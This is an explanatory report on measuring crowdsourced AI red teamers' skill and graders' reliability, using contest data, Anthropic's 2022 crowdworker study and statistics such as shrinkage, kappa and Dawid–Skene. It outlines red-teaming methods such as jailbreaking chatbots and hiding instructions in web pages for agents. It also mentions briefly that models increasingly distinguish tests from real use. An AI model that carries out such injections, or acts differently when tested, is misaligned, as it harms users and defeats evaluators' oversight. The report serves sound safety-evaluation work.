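# Measuring the skill and reliability of crowdsourced AI red teamers

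## What do crowdsourced red teamers do, and what would it mean to measure them?

AI red teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system to learn how it fails before someone malicious does. The US military coined the term for exercises in which some of its own troops played the enemy, and computer-security teams later borrowed it for staged break-ins (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024, *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*). Attacking a language model mostly involves writing. A red teamer tries to get the model to do something its developer has prohibited, either by typing messages to a chatbot or by hiding instructions in a web page that an AI agent (a model that browses, runs code and acts on a user's behalf) will come across.

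Developers assign some red teaming to their own employees and some to large groups of outsiders. Other people, and increasingly other models, then grade whether each attack worked. A developer who pays several hundred outsiders for attacks would like to know which of them are skilled, if only to decide whom to invite back. A week with few successful attacks is also hard to interpret, because the model could be robust or the red teamers could be unskilled.

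### Who is in the crowd

Microtask workers take small paid jobs through an online marketplace or a data vendor, usually without training. Gillespie and colleagues report that Anthropic enlisted several hundred of them early in its model development, told them to "make the AI behave badly", and had the same people assess whether the answers were harmful.

Vetted contractors work under stricter terms. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company that stress-tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, runs private arenas where screened participants sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes attack models without their guardrails. Expert networks recruit people for their knowledge of a field such as chemistry, law or child safety. When OpenAI (2023) opened one, it offered paid work under similar confidentiality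 terms, did not require experience with AI, and told applicants they could work as little as five to ten hours in a year. Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance is a newer example, which Siva Kumar (2026) describes in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* as a partnership with universities, researchers and regional experts.

Other red teamers enter prize competitions, which are open to almost anyone. Gray Swan held its first in September and October 2024, with 631 participants, 25 models to attack and $40,000 in prizes. Its October 2026 contest offered $300,000. Some events rely on volunteers. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, over 2,000 people, including children, attacked large models.

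Headcounts for these communities are much larger than the number of people who actually attack models. Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale* advertises a network of more than 23,000 people, while Kahn gives about 15,000, based on membership of a chat server. For one recent contest, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) counts 464 red teamers and more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, an average of nearly 590 attacks per person. A developer will not collect that many from an expert who gives five hours a year, so its choice of crowd determines much of what it can measure.

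These groups overlap. By June 2025 Gray Swan (2025) had hired more than ten contractors from its contests, so the public leaderboard partly serves to screen people for private work. The public evidence comes mostly from contests because private work is hard to observe. Zhang, Shaw and colleagues (2024) complained in *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* that non-disclosure agreements often make the practice opaque.

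### One attack, from brief to payment

Gray Swan ran the *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* in March and April 2025, with the UK's AI Security Institute among its sponsors. The contest's rules are detailed enough to trace a single piece of work from start to finish.

A participant registers once and reads the brief, which lists behaviours to provoke, such as leaking data from a secured database or making an unauthorised transaction. Gray Swan withholds the names of the models. New behaviours and models arrive each week. The participant picks a model and a behaviour, which together make up the target, and starts writing prompts. Automated tools are not allowed, and the model itself has to produce most of the harmful content.

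The participant then decides which conversations to submit as a "break", the contest's word for a success. In the 2024 contest, Gray Swan counted 100,000 attempts and 10,000 submissions, so the attackers had filtered out nine in ten attempts before any grader saw them. A panel of AI judges rules on each submission immediately. Anyone who disagrees with a ruling can appeal to human experts from the British institute and its American counterpart, who also calibrate the judges.

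Red teamers are paid for attempts that are judged to be breaks, under several formulas at once. A break counts once per person, model and behaviour, even if the person repeats it in different ways. Part of the prize money goes to the people at the top of the leaderboard. Another part is a pool split equally across all breaks, so if there are 3,000 breaks and the pool is $15,000, each break earns $5. The first person to break a given model on every behaviour in a wave gets a $300 bonus, and the ten people with the most breaks get fast-tracked job interviews.

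Developers differ in what they do with a finding. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), staff decide whether an example violates an existing policy or shows that they need a new one, then turn good examples into automated tests to rerun on later models. Governments use the results too. NIST, the US standards agency, calls red-teaming competitions a unique way to assess how well AI systems hold up under adversarial pressure, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and both governments' AI institutes.

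Of all these stages, the brief probably causes the most unnoticed error in comparisons between people. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found thirteen ways in which the instructions differ. Time allowances, for example, ran from thirty minutes to two weeks. They then gave 45 versions of a brief to a model that played the attacker, and aimed the resulting attacks at five models, including the attacker itself. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the brief included worked examples and 14.4% when it did not. They succeeded 15.1% of the time when the brief defined the harm and 18.7% when it did not. These gaps come from comparing five source templates that also differ in other ways, and no humans took part, so the size of the effect on people is unknown. Still, results from red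 teamers who had different briefs are not directly comparable.

### What is left for people to do

Models now do much of the attacking and most of the grading. In the review by Feffer and colleagues, 190 of the 228 items were automated. That count overstates the share in practice, because researchers publish new methods more readily than companies publish exercises. Models do most of the grading because of the volume. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026), one organiser describes a competition with more than two million chats, far too many to hire people to read.

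People still write the instructions, including those that automated attackers follow, and audit the results. They also judge the cases that need an expert. At Scale AI, a data company that red-teams for AI developers, humans wrote 1,849 test prompts and a model judged the answers (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, 2026). But when the target is an agent that writes and runs code, security specialists decide whether what it built is dangerous. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) used automated graders throughout but acknowledged that human evaluation would have been preferable. For some of its attack goals, only a specialist could tell whether a violation did any harm.

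The human contribution to attacks is harder to determine. As of 2024, OpenAI found that automated attackers tended to repeat known strategies or produce new ones that failed, and it was already training models to do better. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) reports that red teaming was more effective overall when people worked interactively with an automated attacker. Gray Swan's current rules require a human participant to drive each agent under test. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do the work, because setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did. The best performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Fredrikson sells access to this crowd and has some interest in its scarcity, but in the same interview he said that an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become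 "pretty competent" without years of experience.

This division of work makes measurement harder. A score earned with an automated assistant measures the person and the assistant together. A human grader who sees only appeals and specialist cases will also look worse than an equally skilled grader who sees everything.

### Attackers and graders leave different records

If three graders each grade the same fifty conversations, the results form a complete table, with one row per grader and one column per conversation. When two graders disagree, either at least one has made a mistake or the rule is vague. With enough shared conversations, a statistician can estimate which graders make mistakes and in which direction, even without an answer key.

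Attackers don't fill in such a table, because each attempt is one person's idea and nobody else had the chance to succeed or fail at it. Two attackers can at most share a target. GSMA's *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, a contest from the mobile industry's trade body, partly addresses this by rotating every participant through every model in 25-minute sessions, but participants choose their own tasks, and someone who picks easy ones will look skilled. Practitioners also seem to see red teaming as different from labelling. Of the 22 whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, 20 thought of it as a search through an endless space of prompts, to be judged by success rate, coverage and diversity, while two thought of it as classification with labelled right answers.

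The grader's mistakes also distort the attacker's record. Suppose 10 of 100 attempts succeed, and the grader recognises nine of them but wrongly counts 5% of the 90 failures as successes. The record then shows 9 + 4.5 = 13.5 successes, a third of which are false.

### Six meanings of "good"

A programme might want to know at least four things about an attacker. The attack success rate is the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts. Severity is how much harm the findings could do. Scale AI grades it from P0 (critical) to P2 (medium) by looking at the request and the answer together. The same working scanner is therefore a medium finding if the user wanted to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a victim. Novelty is whether the attack rests on an idea new to the programme; attacks that share an underlying idea form a strategy cluster. Honesty is whether the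 attacker's claims hold up and whether they report everything they find.

The two measures of a grader are accuracy, or how often the verdict is right, and consistency, or how often the grader gives the same verdict when shown the same conversation again.

In this invented example, three people do both jobs. Each makes 100 attempts on the same targets, then grades the same 50 conversations twice, a week apart.

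| Measure | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed successes in 100 attempts | 30 | 15 | 10 | Ana, Ben, Chloe |
| Critical findings | 1 | 5 | 2 | Ben, Chloe, Ana |
| New strategy clusters | 4 | 3 | 6 | Chloe, Ana, Ben |
| Claims upheld | 30 of 40 (75%) | 15 of 16 (94%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | Ben, Ana, Chloe |
| First verdicts that match an expert panel | 40 of 50 | 42 of 50 | 45 of 50 | Chloe, Ben, Ana |
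| Same verdict both times | 48 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 44 of 50 | Ana, Chloe, Ben |

Three people can be ranked in six orders, and the table's six rows produce all of them. The numbers were chosen to do this, and in a real crowd some of these qualities may well go together. But everything in the table is plausible. A crowd could include someone like Ana, who reuses a few tricks that work, and someone like Chloe, who tries odd things and claims too much.

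Even within a single row, the ranking can depend on the denominator. If the programme divides successes by submissions instead of attempts, the success rate becomes the same as the "claims upheld" row, and Ben ranks above Ana. That row only partly measures honesty, because it reveals when people claim too much but not when they find a failure and don't report it.

Real programmes score participants differently. GSMA ranks them by number of successes and uses the success rate to break ties, which would suit Ana. The British-sponsored challenge would count at most one success per model and behaviour, which might reduce Ana's thirty successes to a handful. Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33*, a small contest at the 2025 conference, rewarded elegance, persuasion and strangeness, so Chloe would have had a chance there.

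### Reliability, validity and the missing answer key

Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same answer when repeated. Statisticians put it on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of the spread between people's scores that reflects lasting differences between them. If half of the spread is luck, reliability is 0.5. Validity is how well a measurement captures what it is supposed to capture. A measurement can be reliable without being very valid. When Ana grades the same 50 cases twice, she gives the same verdict on 48 of them, but ten of her first verdicts are wrong, presumably because she has a fixed and slightly mistaken idea of the rule. A leaderboard of total breaks could likewise rank people the same way every month but mostly measure how much free time they have.

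To check validity, a programme needs an independent source of truth, and in red teaming only part of that truth is available. Staff can confirm a reported failure by reading the conversation and running the attack again. But practitioners told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that an attack may work on one run and fail on the next, and that a model may answer a dangerous request with instructions that would never work. These are problems of judgement, though, which more graders or better experts can reduce.

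How much a red teamer has missed is hard to measure, because no complete list of a model's failures exists. A red teamer who finds 12 genuine failures has found 80% of them if the model has 15, but only 3% if it has 400. The organiser of the two-million-chat competition doubted that a complete list could exist, since new exploits keep appearing. A programme can plant a weakness and see who finds it, but a planted failure may not resemble a natural one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Some failures may therefore not appear during red teaming, however skilled the red teamer.

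## How much do red teamers differ, and how much of that is luck?

If several hundred equally skilled people attacked the same model, some would still finish well ahead of others. Models answer with some randomness, and a person who tries five ideas may happen to try the good one first. We therefore can't infer much about skill from a spread in results without estimating how much spread luck alone would produce.

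### Anthropic's 324 crowdworkers

Anthropic's early crowd of red teamers is probably still the best documented. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) collected 38,961 attacks from 324 people in the United States between November 2021 and June 2022. They recruited 307 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and 17 through Upwork, a site for freelancers.

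Much of the design holds up, although the models are long obsolete. Workers talked to an AI assistant that came in three sizes, each with four kinds of protection, for a total of twelve versions. The protection ranged from none, through a prompt telling the model to be harmless, to training on human feedback. Ganguli and colleagues assigned versions at random and did not tell workers which one they had, so nobody could look skilled by picking a weak one.

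However, the random assignment can't have covered all twelve versions from the start, because Anthropic built the better-protected ones later, using data from attacks on the prompted model. People who left early presumably never attacked them. Nearly half of all the attacks (17,739) targeted a single version.

At each turn, the worker saw two possible answers and chose the more harmful one. At the end of the conversation, the worker rated the attack from 0 ("not successful") to 4 ("very successful"). Each task consisted of five conversations, and workers could do more than one task. Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 per task.

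About 50 people came back repeatedly and produced about 80% of the attacks, an average of roughly 620 each. Everyone else averaged fewer than 30.

### A term for every worker

Ganguli and colleagues worried that such an uneven crowd might have distorted their comparison of models, so they fitted a linear mixed-effects model. This is a regression that estimates several influences on an outcome at once, including one for each person. Written out, theirs looks like this:

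score = baseline + size + protection + (size × protection) + *a* · intent + *b* · platform + *u*(worker) + error

The score measures how harmless the assistant's worst answer in the conversation was, so a lower score means a more successful attack. They also fitted a version that predicted the worker's own rating. The terms for size and protection account for some models being harder to break, and their product lets the effect of protection vary with size. Intent measures how harmful the worker's plan sounded, based on a short description the worker wrote before attacking. Platform records whether the worker came from Mechanical Turk.

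The term *u* is the worker's random intercept, a fixed amount that the model adds to every score that worker gets. Suppose Dana's attacks average 0.4 on a version where the other terms predict 0.9, and Eli's average 0.0 on a version where they predict 0.1. Eli has the lower, and so better, raw score, but Dana gets the better intercept because she beat her prediction by 0.5 and Eli beat his by only 0.1. The intercept is called "random" because the model treats the workers as draws from a bell curve centred on zero, whose width it estimates along with the other terms. The model is called "mixed" because it combines random terms like this one with fixed ones. Feffer and colleagues used a mixed model suited to yes-or-no outcomes in their 2026 study of red-teaming briefs.

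Ganguli and colleagues concluded from the 2022 data that some workers were particularly effective and others were not. Their main findings about the models did not change when they accounted for these differences. They plotted every worker's intercept with a 95% confidence interval, but they did not report the width of the bell curve for these intercepts. Comparing that width with the size of the error term would show most directly how much the choice of worker matters relative to the ordinary variation from one conversation to the next.

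### What a worker's estimate includes besides skill

Workers chose their own topics, and some topics were easier. Attacks that asked for advice on committing violence seemed to succeed more often than attempts to elicit offensive language. A worker who always asked about violence would get an intercept that overstated their skill. The intent term corrects for some of this, but only crudely, because it comes from an automated scorer that wasn't trained on this kind of text.

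Whether a programme should correct for topic depends on how it will use its red teamers. If it wants people who find failures, knowing where to look is part of the skill, and correcting for topic removes some of that skill from the estimate. If it plans to hand out a fixed list of behaviours to provoke, a talent for choosing topics won't help, so the estimate should exclude it. The platform term raises a similar problem. Each worker belonged to only one platform, so the intercepts mostly compare people with others from the same platform. If all 17 Upwork freelancers had been excellent, most of their skill would have been attributed to the platform term.

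The outcome measure is weaker still. Anthropic scored harmlessness with another AI model, which it had trained on the red teamers' own choices of the more harmful answer. The red teamers had therefore helped define the measure used to judge them, and the busiest 50 presumably influenced it most. The score correlated only loosely with the workers' own ratings, and human reviewers also often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded.

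A judge can also make equally skilled people appear to differ. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that if a judge's error rates differ between two models, their measured attack success rates can differ widely even when their true rates are the same. The same reasoning applies to attackers. Suppose two people each succeed in 20 of 100 attempts, and the judge recognises 18 of each person's 20 successes. Because their styles differ, the judge also counts 5% of one person's 80 failures as successes and 15% of the other's. It therefore records 22 successes for the first person and 30 for the second.

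### Pulling small samples towards the average

Even with a perfect judge, a red teamer's score is less reliable after five attempts than after 200. Statisticians usually handle this with shrinkage, which moves each person's score towards the group average, and moves it further when there is less data on that person. Mixed-effects models shrink random intercepts automatically.

Take an invented crowd that succeeds in 35% of its attempts, which happens to be about how often Anthropic's workers rated their own attacks as successful. Before seeing anything of a newcomer, a statistician might describe their likely success rate with a Beta distribution, a curve over the range from 0 to 100% whose shape depends on two numbers. The two numbers behave like imaginary successes and failures. Beta(3.5, 6.5) amounts to ten imaginary attempts, of which 3.5 succeeded. Real results are then added to the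 imaginary ones:

estimate = (3.5 + successes) ÷ (10 + attempts)

The estimate adds ten imaginary attempts, 3.5 of them successful, to each person's record. A person with 4 successes in 5 attempts has a raw rate of 80% but an estimate of 7.5 ÷ 15, or 50%. A person with 120 successes in 200 attempts has a raw rate of 60% and an estimate of 123.5 ÷ 210, or about 59%, and so ranks higher. The first person's estimate moves further from the raw rate because real attempts make up only a third of the total, compared with 95% for the second person. Under these assumptions, there is still about a one in four chance that the first person is the better attacker.

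Using ten imaginary attempts assumes that people's true success rates have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of about 14 percentage points. Assuming a different spread changes the estimates and can undo the reversal.

| Spread of true success rates | Distribution | Estimate for 4 in 5 | Estimate for 120 in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | Beta(35, 65) | 37% | 52% |
| 14 points | Beta(3.5, 6.5) | 50% | 59% |
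| 34 points | Beta(0.35, 0.65) | 73% | 60% |

If people barely differ, four successes in five is almost certainly luck. If they differ enormously, it is decent evidence of talent.

The spread in skill has to be estimated from data. Suppose everyone in the crowd makes 20 attempts, and luck alone would give their success rates a standard deviation of about 10.2 points. If the observed standard deviation is 17.6 points, subtracting the squares (17.6² − 10.2² ≈ 206) and taking the square root leaves about 14 points of lasting difference between people. A programme with only a dozen red teamers can't estimate this well, so its shrunken scores are uncertain too.

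Shrinking red teamers' scores towards a group average lowers the average error across a crowd, but it underrates an exceptional newcomer until they have made many attempts. The result also depends on the group chosen, and it would be a mistake to pull a penetration tester's score towards the average for Mechanical Turk workers. Shrunken scores are a reasonable guide to whom to invite back but a poor basis for pay, since nobody should earn less for a success because other people usually fail.

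### Would the ranking repeat?

Split-half reliability tests whether a ranking of red teamers would come out the same a second time. The programme randomly divides each person's attempts into two halves, calculates a success rate for each half, and correlates the two rates across the crowd. The correlation is close to 1 if the people who do well in one half also do well in the other, and close to 0 if the ranking is pure luck.

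One random split can mislead, so researchers repeat the split many times. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) used 1,000 splits to check a set of survey results. The correlation between halves also understates the reliability of the full score, because each half contains only half the data. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this by estimating the full score's reliability as 2*r* ÷ (1 + *r*), where *r* is the correlation between halves. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) applied the same procedure to AI models' answers to benchmark questions, and the correction raised the lowest correlation on one benchmark from 0.60 to 0.75.

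For the invented crowd with a 14-point spread, theory predicts that a score based on *n* attempts has a reliability of *n* ÷ (*n* + 10). Shrinkage gives a person's own results the same weight.

| Attempts per person | Correlation between halves | Reliability of the full score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 40 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 90 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 200 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

A high figure may not reflect skill, because someone who always picks easy topics, or always rates their own attacks generously, will do so in both halves. Repetition also inflates the figure. Some of Anthropic's workers filled in one template repeatedly, and near-copies of the same attack would appear in both halves. Splitting by topic or by week is a stricter test because it measures whether a person's success carries over to different work.

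Anyone could run these tests on Anthropic's data. The public release includes everything the mixed-effects model needs: an anonymous number for each worker (from 0 to 318), the platform, the model's size and type, the intent score, the harmlessness score and the worker's own rating. Yet there seems to be no published reanalysis by worker, so the most basic question about the 324 workers, whether those who did well once did well again, is apparently still open four years after the release. Later users of the data have mostly studied the text. AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team*, a page from a Stanford lab, records how 81 models responded to 995 of the transcripts, used as fixed test questions. *STAR* (2024) grouped the conversations by theme to compare their coverage with that of other red-teaming exercises. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* audited Anthropic's "helpful and harmless" dataset for the quality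 of its content and its effect on models trained with it.

### Twenty people, about four attempts each

Many studies collect far less from each person. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of regional South Korean universities, who face a stereotype that they are less able than people who studied in Seoul. Participants had 45 minutes to make a chatbot of their choice produce that stereotype. They made 82 attempts, an average of 4.1 each, and judged 52 successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 too ambiguous to call. The study suits its purpose, which was to learn how people use their own experience in attacks and what emotional strain this causes them, but about four attempts per person are too few to show who was good at red teaming.

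One participant failed at every attempt, but this could be luck. If all 20 people were equally skilled and each attempt had the same 63% chance of success (52 in 82), a person making four attempts would fail all four about 1.8% of the time. In a group of 20, the chance that at least one person would do so is about 30%. Under the same assumptions, about three people would succeed on all four attempts. By a standard calculation, someone with no successes in four attempts could have a true success rate as high as 60%, and someone with three successes in four could have a rate anywhere from 19% to 99%.

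Ambiguous cases also make the scores less certain. The group's success rate is 63% if they count as failures and 80% if they count as successes. With four attempts per person, reclassifying one case changes an individual's score by 25 percentage points.

Participants also learned as they went. Kim and colleagues observed that people struggled at first and improved markedly after their first success. The interviews support this, and one participant described getting the hang of it. But some of the improvement in success rates is built in, because every attempt before a first success is by definition a failure. Coin tosses would show the same kind of improvement after the first head. Where people did learn, an average over four attempts combines their performance as beginners with their performance half an hour later, when they were more practised.

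The study includes one result about individual differences, which is that people who were more sensitive to bias had more successes, with a correlation of 0.49. With 20 people, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.06 to 0.77. Participants also judged their own attacks, so a person who notices bias easily would record more successes from the same answers. The correlation is also suspiciously high for such short records. If four attempts gave a reliability of 0.29, as in the invented crowd, even a perfect measure of skill would be expected to correlate with the results at only about 0.54.

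*PersonaTeaming*, a study in which people attacked a model with help from an automated assistant, has the same problem. One participant edited the assistant's suggestions nine times and had four successes, while another edited three times and had none. *PersonaTeaming* acknowledges the small sample but still suggests that further editing is the more productive strategy. If every edit had a one-in-three chance of working, three edits would all fail about 30% of the time.

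Telling two people apart takes much more data. If one person's true success rate is 70% and another's is 50%, a programme needs about 93 attempts from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the pace of the Korean study, that is around 17 hours of work. Most participants in that study wanted more than 45 minutes, but their distress rose sharply over the session, and the researchers recommended follow-up support for five people because of their reactions. For this kind of red teaming, collecting enough attempts to rank people might harm them.

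### Volume and skill

Large competitions produce plenty of data, at least on their busiest participants. In a 2026 contest, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to slip hidden instructions to AI agents. Dziemian and colleagues counted 8,648 successes and found that the top 50 participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. They took this as a sign that "a small number of skilled participants" had a disproportionate influence on the results.

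Persistence explains the paper's own figures at least as well as skill does. The top 50 people accounted for about 88% of attempts, submissions for judging and successes alike. If the same 50 people lead all three counts, they averaged nearly 4,800 attempts and 152 successes each, while the other 414 averaged 79 attempts and 2.5 successes. Both groups then succeeded in about 3.2% of attempts. If the busiest people were much better per attempt, their share of successes would be clearly larger than their share of attempts.

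The comparison is rough because the published shares are rounded and the top 50 by attempts may not be quite the same people as the top 50 by successes. The choice of target could also mask skill. Participants moved freely between models on which attacks succeeded between 0.5% and 8.5% of the time, so if the best attackers spent their time on the hardest models, they would look average until someone adjusted for difficulty. The other 414 participants had such low success rates that their skill is almost impossible to judge from their records. A person with 79 attempts and an average chance of success would have no successes about one time in twelve.

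Contest rules encourage participants to make many attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that in the British-sponsored challenge, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, or some 900 each, and had over 62,000 successes. Part of the $171,800 in prizes went to those with the most successes. About one attempt in 29 worked, so a participant no better than average could still climb the leaderboard by trying more often. The extra findings have some value to the developer, but a high rank earned this way is a poor reason to hire someone by the hour.

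Some red teamers also succeed by reusing other people's attacks. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied the logs of Tensor Trust, an online game from 2023 and 2024 in which players guarded an account with instructions to a language model and tried to break into other players' accounts. Each player could read every attack made against them. The 3,244 attackers made 415,644 attacks, of which 7.9% succeeded. In 23.2% of the successful attacks that made the model grant access directly, the attacker used a text that someone had earlier used against them. Players could have found these texts elsewhere, but within a week they used 10% of the attacks that had broken their own defences, compared with 0.03% of comparable attacks they had never received. Most of this reuse came from players who were already attacking heavily. A busy player may therefore build up a stock of other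 people's working attacks, and the resulting success would look like that player's own stable ability in a split-half test.

The best hint of individual talent in the 2026 contest is that four participants each wrote an entire family of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models. Dziemian and colleagues found five such families in all, the largest of which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A success rate would not have singled these four people out. But four out of 464 is too few to rule out luck, and a participant who makes thousands of attempts has more chances to find a widely effective attack by chance.

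## Can we tell which graders to trust?

Graders decide which of a red teamer's attempts succeeded, so their mistakes affect the red teamer's score. Programmes can test graders on conversations for which staff already know the correct grade, but most conversations have no known correct grade. Programmes usually start by giving several graders the same conversations and measuring how often they agree.

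### Agreement beyond chance

Graders agree fairly often by luck alone. If two graders say "yes, the attack worked" to a random 35% of conversations without reading any of them, they will still give the same verdict about 55% of the time (0.35² + 0.65² = 0.545). Fleiss's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

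Observed agreement is the share of pairs of graders who gave a conversation the same verdict, averaged over all conversations. Chance agreement is the sum of the squares of each verdict's share of the total, as above. Kappa is 1 when graders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

Suppose three graders read the same 100 conversations. They agree unanimously on 70 and split two to one on 30, and 35% of their verdicts are yes. In a split, only one of the three pairs of graders agrees, so observed agreement is 0.70 + 0.30 × ⅓ = 0.80. The agreement expected by chance is 0.35² + 0.65² = 0.545. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.545) ÷ (1 − 0.545), or 0.56.

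Anthropic's graders did about this well at best. After their main experiment in 2022, Ganguli and colleagues drew 1,000 transcripts at random, half from attacks on a prompted model and half from attacks on a model trained with human feedback. Three freelancers rated each transcript on the 0-to-4 scale the attackers had used for their own attacks. Kappa was 0.32 across the three freelancers and the attacker. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers counted ratings of 3 and 4 as yes and lower ratings as no, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's rating.

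The four graders form six pairs, three of which include the attacker. If chance agreement was similar for all six, a kappa of 0.49 overall and 0.55 among the reviewers implies about 0.43 between an attacker and a reviewer. Kappa can't show whether this lower agreement arose because attackers rated their own attacks too generously or because they understood better than the reviewers what they were trying to get.

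Much of the rise from 0.32 to 0.49 probably comes from the measure itself. Fleiss's kappa counts a 3 against a 4 as the same amount of disagreement as a 0 against a 4, and reducing the scale to yes or no hides many of the small differences. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, can count small differences as smaller disagreements. Simplifying the scale did not raise alpha in *STAR*, a red-teaming study by Google researchers, where it was 0.50 on a four-point scale and 0.47 as yes or no.

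Kappa also falls when successes are rare. If three graders all say no to 85 of 100 conversations, and on each of the other 15 only one grader says yes, they agree 90% of the time. They would agree 90.5% of the time by chance, so kappa is slightly negative. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures, discusses how lopsided labels and missing data affect these measures, and recommends also publishing confidence intervals and the pattern of disagreements. The adjectives researchers attach to kappa don't help much. Ganguli and colleagues called their results "poor to fair", while *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses* (2025), a study of psychological defence mechanisms in conversation, described a kappa of 0.496 as moderate.

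### Graders can agree and be wrong

Some of Anthropic's red teamers asked the model for instructions for making weapons or drugs. Ganguli and colleagues doubted whether their crowdworkers had the expertise to judge the answers. Three graders who don't know chemistry might all accept a recipe that would never work, and their agreement would raise kappa even though they were all wrong.

Training graders together has a similar drawback. In the study of defence mechanisms, two people labelled practice conversations in four rounds and met after each round to discuss their disagreements and revise the instructions. Kappa rose from 0.496 to roughly 0.67, and was still 0.639 when they labelled the full dataset independently. Such meetings can clarify a vague rule, but they can also spread one person's mistake to the other graders, and kappa rises in both cases.

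Graders also disagree with themselves. *Consistency is Key* (2023) found that, across four language tasks, people changed some of their answers when given the same items again after a delay. This limits how well anyone else can agree with them. If a grader repeats only 80% of their own yes-or-no verdicts, even a colleague who always predicts the grader's most likely verdict will match the grader's actual verdict at most 89% of the time.

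### The Dawid–Skene model

Doctors had this problem long before AI developers did. When several clinicians record different answers about the same patient, a hospital may be unable to find out who was right. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the right answers.

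Their model assumes that every item has one true answer that nobody can see. For red teaming, the answer is whether the attack succeeded. Each grader has a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each verdict for each true answer. With yes-or-no verdicts, two numbers summarise the table, the share of real successes the grader recognises and the share of failures the grader correctly rejects. A strict grader may score well on failures and badly on successes, which a single accuracy figure would not show.

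The estimation alternates between two steps. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used the method to label how engaged people looked in videos, gives a simple description. The procedure starts with a first guess at the true answers, such as the majority verdict. One step treats the current answers as correct and calculates each grader's error rates. The other uses those error rates to recalculate the answers. The two steps repeat until little changes. Statisticians call this the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, which Dawid and Skene described as "slow but sure".

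To recalculate an answer, the method gives each possible answer *k* a weight:

weight of *k* = π(*k*) × θ₁(*k*, *v*₁) × θ₂(*k*, *v*₂) × θ₃(*k*, *v*₃)

Here π(*k*) is how common answer *k* is overall, and θ₁(*k*, *v*₁) is the chance that grader 1 would give their actual verdict, *v*₁, if *k* is true. The probability of an answer is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

Suppose 35% of attacks succeed. Fiona, who is right 90% of the time on both successes and failures, says an attack succeeded. George and Hana, who are each right 60% of the time, say it failed.

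| True answer | How common | Fiona says yes | George says no | Hana says no | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0504 |
| Failure | 0.65 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0234 |

The majority verdict is no, but the probability of success is 0.0504 ÷ (0.0504 + 0.0234), or about 68%. Fiona's yes multiplies the odds of success by nine, while each no from George or Hana only divides them by 1.5. If four graders like George said no against her yes, the probability would fall just below 50%.

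The other step uses these probabilities as fractional counts. Say Fiona has judged three conversations, with current success probabilities of 68%, 95% and 10%, and said yes to the first two. The expected number of successes is 1.73, and she said yes to 1.63 of them, so the new estimate is that she recognises 94% of successes.

A majority of these three graders is right about 79% of the time, which is worse than Fiona alone. With the correct error rates, the Dawid–Skene model always gives Fiona's answer, so it is right 90% of the time. But if all three graders were right 70% of the time, the model would give the same answers as majority voting, and estimating the error rates would only add another possible source of error. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) proved that the Dawid–Skene method's error can shrink exponentially and that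 the method estimates workers' abilities accurately, but it also found pitfalls in the method when comparing it with majority voting.

### How agreement reveals error rates

We can discover that Fiona is right 90% of the time without an answer key by looking at how often each pair of graders agrees. If graders err independently and are equally accurate on successes and failures, two graders with accuracies *a* and *b* agree on a fraction *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) of conversations. Fiona therefore agrees with George 58% of the time and with Hana equally often, while George and Hana agree with each other only 52% of the time.

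These three rates are enough to work backwards. They exceed 50% by 0.08, 0.08 and 0.02, and a little algebra gives

(2*a* − 1)² = 2 × 0.08 × 0.08 ÷ 0.02 = 0.64

for Fiona's accuracy *a*, so *a* is 0.9. The full model does something similar, but allows different error rates for successes and failures.

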